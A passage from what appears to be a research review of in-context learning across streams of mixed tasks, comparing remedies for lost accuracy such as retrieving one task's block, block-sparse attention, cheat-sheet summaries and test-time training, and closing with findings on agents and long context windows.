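Ordinary documents seldom contain demonstrations of one task followed by demonstrations of another, so a model gets little practice at switching rules. Rød and colleagues trained small transformers on prompts with a single rule, and these models had trouble when the rule changed. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* trained a small model on prompts that each held one task. Given a prompt with equal shares of two tasks, the model split its probability about evenly between their answers, so blending can appear even in a model that was never trained on mixed prompts.

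The length of the training texts also changes how much a model relies on its prompt. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models with 20 million to 750 million weights on the same ten billion tokens of books, cut into pieces of 512 to 32,768 tokens. Without demonstrations, accuracy on language-understanding and multiple-choice tests peaked when the pieces were about 2,000 tokens long and declined with longer ones, in models of every size. They attribute the decline to a model having less need to store information in its weights when the text in view already provides it.

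They tested this by finetuning Qwen3 models on exam questions, each preceded by eight documents. When all eight came from the question's own subject, the models later did better with documents that supported the right answer, but worse with misleading documents or none at all. Updating only the attention layers made models more dependent on the documents, while updating only the other layers made them less dependent.

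In a task stream, a model that relies more on its prompt might make better use of the right block, or it might follow the wrong ones more readily. The declining scores come from short test inputs, so they show that long-window training can hurt performance on short prompts, but they don't explain failures on long ones. In another experiment, with artificial tasks, training with more demonstrations made models depend more on them for two of the four tasks and made little difference for the other two. Any effect on streams may therefore vary by task.

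### The mechanisms against the findings

The table's second column lists what researchers measured inside models or by altering them. The other columns are inferences, because researchers took none of these measurements during a task stream or on the models that collapsed in very long prompts.

| Mechanism | Measured directly | Stream loss grows with demonstrations per task | Stream loss barely changes with more tasks | Grouping demonstrations by label lowers accuracy | Some models collapse near 128,000 tokens |
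|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention dilution | Yes, in retrieval beyond the training length | Only if the relevant tokens' lead shrinks | Predicts a growing loss | No clear prediction | Possible |
| Position | Yes, in retrieval beyond the training length | Possible, as blocks move further away | Predicts a growing loss | Fits two open models, but not GPT-4-turbo or Gemini | Possible |
| Blended task representations | Yes, in short mixed prompts | No clear prediction | Predicts a growing loss | Does not apply | Does not apply |
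| Label bias | Partly, by disabling attention components | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Fits where late labels win | No clear prediction |
| Training | Yes for reliance on the prompt, no for streams | Possible | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Possible |

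## What restores the lost accuracy?

Xu and colleagues found in two models that accuracy in a task stream returns to its single-task level when a search program keeps only the tested task's demonstrations in the prompt. Other remedies keep more of the prompt or replace it with something shorter. Most reduce the computation that long prompts require without improving accuracy, and none has been tested on a task stream.

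The remedies differ in what they remove:

| Remedy | Less text for the question to attend to | Removes other tasks | Brings the relevant material closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the tested task's block and drop the rest | yes | yes | yes |
| Store the demonstrations in blocks and attend to some of them | yes | only if the search skips them | yes |
| Replace the demonstrations with a written summary | yes | only if each task has its own summary | yes |
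| Train briefly on the demonstrations and leave them in the prompt | no | no | no |

### Keeping one block and dropping the rest

Xu and colleagues used 16 tasks with four demonstrations per class. An off-the-shelf search model chose one of the 16 blocks, and the new prompt contained only that block, the repeated instruction and the test input. This cut the prompt from about 16,000 tokens to about 1,000.

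| What the prompt held | Mistral-7B | FILM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| all 16 blocks | 74.8% | 75.4% |
| the block that the search model chose | 79.0% | 80.1% |
| the task's own block (single-task prompt) | 78.6% | 79.6% |

The search recovered all of the lost accuracy. It scored slightly higher than the single-task prompt, which may be due to chance or to the repeated instruction that the single-task prompt lacks. Replaying the block beside the question, which shortens the distance but keeps the other tasks, had recovered only 1.6 and 2.9 points.

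The search has an easy job in this test. It receives the stream already cut into 16 blocks, each block opens with its instruction, and the question repeats one of those instructions word for word. The search doesn't even have to be very accurate. Suppose it picks a wrong block with probability e, and a wrong block leaves Mistral-7B at its zero-shot accuracy of 68.1%. The average accuracy is then

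78.6 − 10.5 × e

This accuracy stays above the stream's 74.8% until the search picks the wrong block 36% of the time. For FILM-7B, the limit is 49%. A wrong block could lower accuracy more than this estimate assumes if the model answers freely and uses the other task's labels.

Many real prompts don't mark where one task ends and the next begins. A conversation can drift between tasks without a heading, and a program would then have to guess the boundaries. The interleaved stream that lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy further has no single-task blocks, but a program could still collect the demonstrations that carry the right instruction. If the demonstrations had no instructions, the program could only look for inputs that resemble the new one, and the most similar tweet might be labelled for humour when the user wants a label for emotion.

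The method also fails when the request doesn't identify the task ("do the same with this one"), or when the answer depends on two passages, such as a rule and a later correction to it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a simple search solves their benchmark. They defend testing models on the full stream partly because it makes experiments easy to control. They also cite earlier work in which long prompts needed simpler software than search, gave better answers to questions that draw on several passages, and avoided search errors that carry over into the answer.

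Dropping the other tasks would probably lower the accuracy of models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which were on average more accurate in the stream than on single tasks.

### Attending to part of a stored set

A provider can't cache a prompt that changes with each question, but with a fixed, cached set every question attends to all the demonstrations.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Dynamic Block-Sparse Attention*, combine the two approaches. They randomly divide the demonstrations into blocks of 50. Each block attends only to itself, the two blocks before it and the first block, a pattern close to the one that worked for Bertsch and colleagues. They store the resulting vectors. For each question, BM25 then picks 30% of the blocks, and the question attends only to those and the first block.

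They tested this on the five classification datasets that Bertsch and colleagues used. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B with 90,000 tokens of demonstrations. Times are relative to the second row.

| Method | Accuracy | Set-up time | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| All demonstrations, stored | 91% | 6.5 | 0.06 |
| 30% chosen per question, processed afresh | 91% | 1 | 1 |
| 30% chosen per question from stored blocks | 90% | 4 | 0.053 |
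| LoRA finetuning on the same demonstrations | 83% | over 1,500 | 0.046 |

Block-sparse attention loses about a point of accuracy and answers almost as fast as a finetuned model. Set-up with 30,000 tokens took 6 seconds, while finetuning took more than 20 minutes. The main drawback is storage, since the vectors for 90,000 tokens take up 11.1 GB, compared with 0.01 GB for the weights added by a LoRA adapter.

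Using selected blocks is faster than using the full stored set, by an amount that depends on the model. Llama 2 with 30,000 tokens answered 3.4 questions per second with selected blocks and 1.5 with the full set. Llama 3.1, which stores its vectors more compactly, answered 12.8 and 11.6. The paper's summary row lists an average accuracy of 84% for selected blocks on Llama 2, but the five scores average 82%, compared with 85% for demonstrations processed afresh.

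These tests had no lost accuracy for selection to recover, because the full 90,000 tokens already gave 91%. Within a single task, placing the most relevant blocks last, nearest to the question, made almost no difference. It changed the Llama 2 model's average accuracy from 83.4% to 83.5%.

In a task stream, the method would let one task influence another's stored vectors, because each block's vectors depend on the two blocks before it. This influence would remain even after the search had dropped the other task's blocks. Cutting the blocks at task boundaries and starting afresh there would avoid this, but it again requires known boundaries. Xiao and colleagues also expect no benefit on tasks that need all the demonstrations together, such as estimating the percentage of positive reviews in a set.

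### Summarising the demonstrations

A model can also read all the demonstrations once and write down what it learns from them. Honda, Murakami and Zhang (2025), in *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet*, had GPT-4.1 do this for eight tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The tasks included judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible and naming the shape that a drawing command produces. GPT-4.1 read 100 or 150 demonstrations with explanations and wrote a cheat sheet for the cases that were hard for it. The final prompt contained the cheat sheet and two demonstrations to show the answer format.

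| Prompt | Accuracy | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 demonstrations | 87.1% | 2,334 |
| 100 or 150 demonstrations | 91.0% | 42,461 |
| 8 retrieved by shared words (BM25) | 86.9% | 2,024 |
| 8 retrieved by similar meaning | 89.1% | 2,294 |
| Cheat sheet and 2 demonstrations | 90.0% | 2,036 |

The cheat sheet kept three of the four percentage points of accuracy that the extra demonstrations had added, with about 5% of the tokens. The remaining one-point gap is about eight of the tasks' 787 combined test questions and may be chance. On one task, answering all the test questions with 150 demonstrations cost $1.20, even at the discounted price for cached text, and took 288 seconds. With the cheat sheet, it cost 6.5 cents and took 159 seconds. These figures exclude writing the sheet, which is done once.

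Honda and colleagues chose these eight tasks because accuracy had been more than a point higher with many demonstrations than with eight. Their results on other tasks come closer to showing a recovery. On competition mathematics, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 86.3% with eight demonstrations, 82.3% with 400 and 88.0% with a cheat sheet. On graduate-level science questions, the scores were 57.1%, 56.7% and 60.4%. The mathematics test had 100 questions, so the 5.7-point difference between 400 demonstrations and the cheat sheet is about six questions. GPT-4.1 gave more answers in the wrong format when it had long sets of demonstrations, and a shorter prompt would help prevent this.

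A summary can also contain a wrong rule. In one task, the model must decide which person a pronoun refers to, and the right answer is sometimes "ambiguous". The cheat sheet given to GPT-4.1 included advice to settle such cases by common sense. Because the sheet is readable text, the researchers could replace that advice with a ban on outside knowledge, which raised accuracy from 87.0% to 89.7%. They made the change after studying the model's errors, so the gain might be smaller on new questions.

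Cheat sheets probably suit tasks with a few general rules better than tasks like sorting bank requests into 77 types. Models seem to sort such requests by looking up similar examples, which a short summary leaves out. Honda and colleagues tested their main method only on reasoning tasks. In a stream of tasks, each task would also need its own sheet, because a joint summary would still mix them.

### Training on the demonstrations

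The last remedy, test-time training, gives up the fixed weights that define ICL and updates the model's weights on the demonstrations just before it answers. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) turned each task's demonstrations into practice prompts. They hid the answer to one demonstration, put the others before it, and trained a LoRA adapter to predict the answers. They repeated this for different demonstrations in 40 random orders. The updated model then answered the real questions with all the demonstrations in its prompt.

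On the 27 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, with ten demonstrations each, Llama 3.1 8B scored 40.9% zero-shot, 50.5% with ordinary ICL and 57.8% after test-time training. Training on the same examples without other demonstrations in the prompt reached only 51.5%, so most of the gain over ICL came from including those demonstrations during training. Twelve tasks improved by at least 2 points over ICL, and two got worse by at least 2 points, including evaluating true-or-false expressions, which fell from 85.7% to 80.4%.

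Tasks can interfere with each other in the weights as they do in a prompt. Akyürek and colleagues compared using a separate adapter for each task with using one shared adapter. The shared adapter was more accurate on BIG-Bench Hard but solved seven fewer of 80 puzzles from ARC, a set of visual puzzles in which the model has to infer how one coloured grid turns into another. They attribute this to the ARC puzzles all having the same format, which makes the tasks hard to tell apart, whereas each BIG-Bench Hard task has its own plain-text instruction.

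Finetuning delays the first answer. Xiao and colleagues needed more than 20 minutes to finetune on 30,000 tokens of demonstrations, although ten demonstrations would take much less time. *Test-Time Training Provably Improves Transformers as In-context Learners* (2025) suggests that the amount of training can be small. A single training step brought a significant gain both in its experiments and in its theory, which covers one-layer linear transformers.

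The BIG-Bench Hard results come from prompts with ten demonstrations. They show that training can add to ICL, but not that it restores the accuracy lost in a long prompt. In a stream of similar-looking tasks, each task would need its own adapter, and a program would have to choose the right one for each question. The search model solved this same selection problem on Task Haystack.

### Evidence from agents

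Studies of agents test the common advice to keep prompts short, which Xu and colleagues also give when they warn against putting everything into the context window. The agent studies do not test demonstrations, because an agent's prompt contains its own past work instead of labelled examples.

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, gave nine models sequences of 2 to 32 operations, such as updating account balances, and asked for the final result. Each sequence came in three versions:

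- In the natural version, one operation arrived per turn and the full history stayed in the prompt.
- In the compressed version, the turns were the same, but the prompt kept only a running state and the recent history.
- In the version that the paper calls "padded", all the operations arrived in one turn, without any filler text.

The natural version had the highest success rate at every length. Each doubling of the number of operations cut the odds of success by 36% in the natural version, 50% in the compressed version and 33% in the single-turn version. The difference between the natural and single-turn versions is not significant.

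Mittal concludes that the number of steps, not the length of the context, causes the failures. Errors do accumulate over steps. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, a run of 8 steps succeeds 66% of the time and a run of 16 succeeds 44% of the time. In a separate task, the models had to follow a hidden chain by calling a tool at each link. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in every trial with four links and in 7% of trials with 16 links, when its prompt was probably still short.

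The comparison of the three versions is weaker evidence against length as the cause. In the natural and single-turn versions, the text grows with every operation, so length and the number of steps rise together. The compressed version limits length but also deletes history the model might need. No version adds text while keeping the number of steps constant, as the padding experiment with mathematics problems did. The comparison is good evidence that careless trimming reduces accuracy, but it has little bearing on Task Haystack, where the model picks one label and has no chain of steps in which errors could accumulate.

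Stronger models also benefit from keeping more of their history. *EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) has 134 tasks that each keep an agent working for at least 12 hours. On 42 of them, it compared Claude Opus 4.8 with context windows of 200,000 and one million tokens. The model scored 5.8 points higher with the larger window after 2 hours and 4.4 points higher after 12. Its average on the full benchmark was 51.3 points. With either window, the model could save files and notes outside the prompt, but these did not fully replace the lost history.

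The score at any moment is the best result so far, so it can't fall. If a crowded prompt made an agent worse late in the run, the curve would only flatten. In a separate comparison on 17 tasks, one continuous 12-hour run scored 43.0, while the best of six fresh 2-hour attempts scored 36.1. The continuous run kept its files as well as its prompt, so the 6.9-point gain isn't due to the longer prompt alone.

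These results seem to contradict those of Froger and colleagues, whose agents did worse on software repairs with a million-token window. The kind of history may explain the difference. Their sessions covered up to 40 separate repairs, and much of the text was therefore about finished work. An *EdgeBench* agent spends 12 hours on one problem and may need any of its earlier results. The models and the software around them also differed, and neither study directly varied how relevant the history was.

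Agents can safely remove outdated text from their prompts. In the coding agents that Zheng and colleagues studied, 26% of Claude Sonnet 4's file reads repeated an earlier one, and old copies led the agents to try to edit code that no longer existed. Removing the duplicate and outdated copies reduced the input per task by 9% to 50% and token costs by up to 51%, while accuracy stayed about the same.
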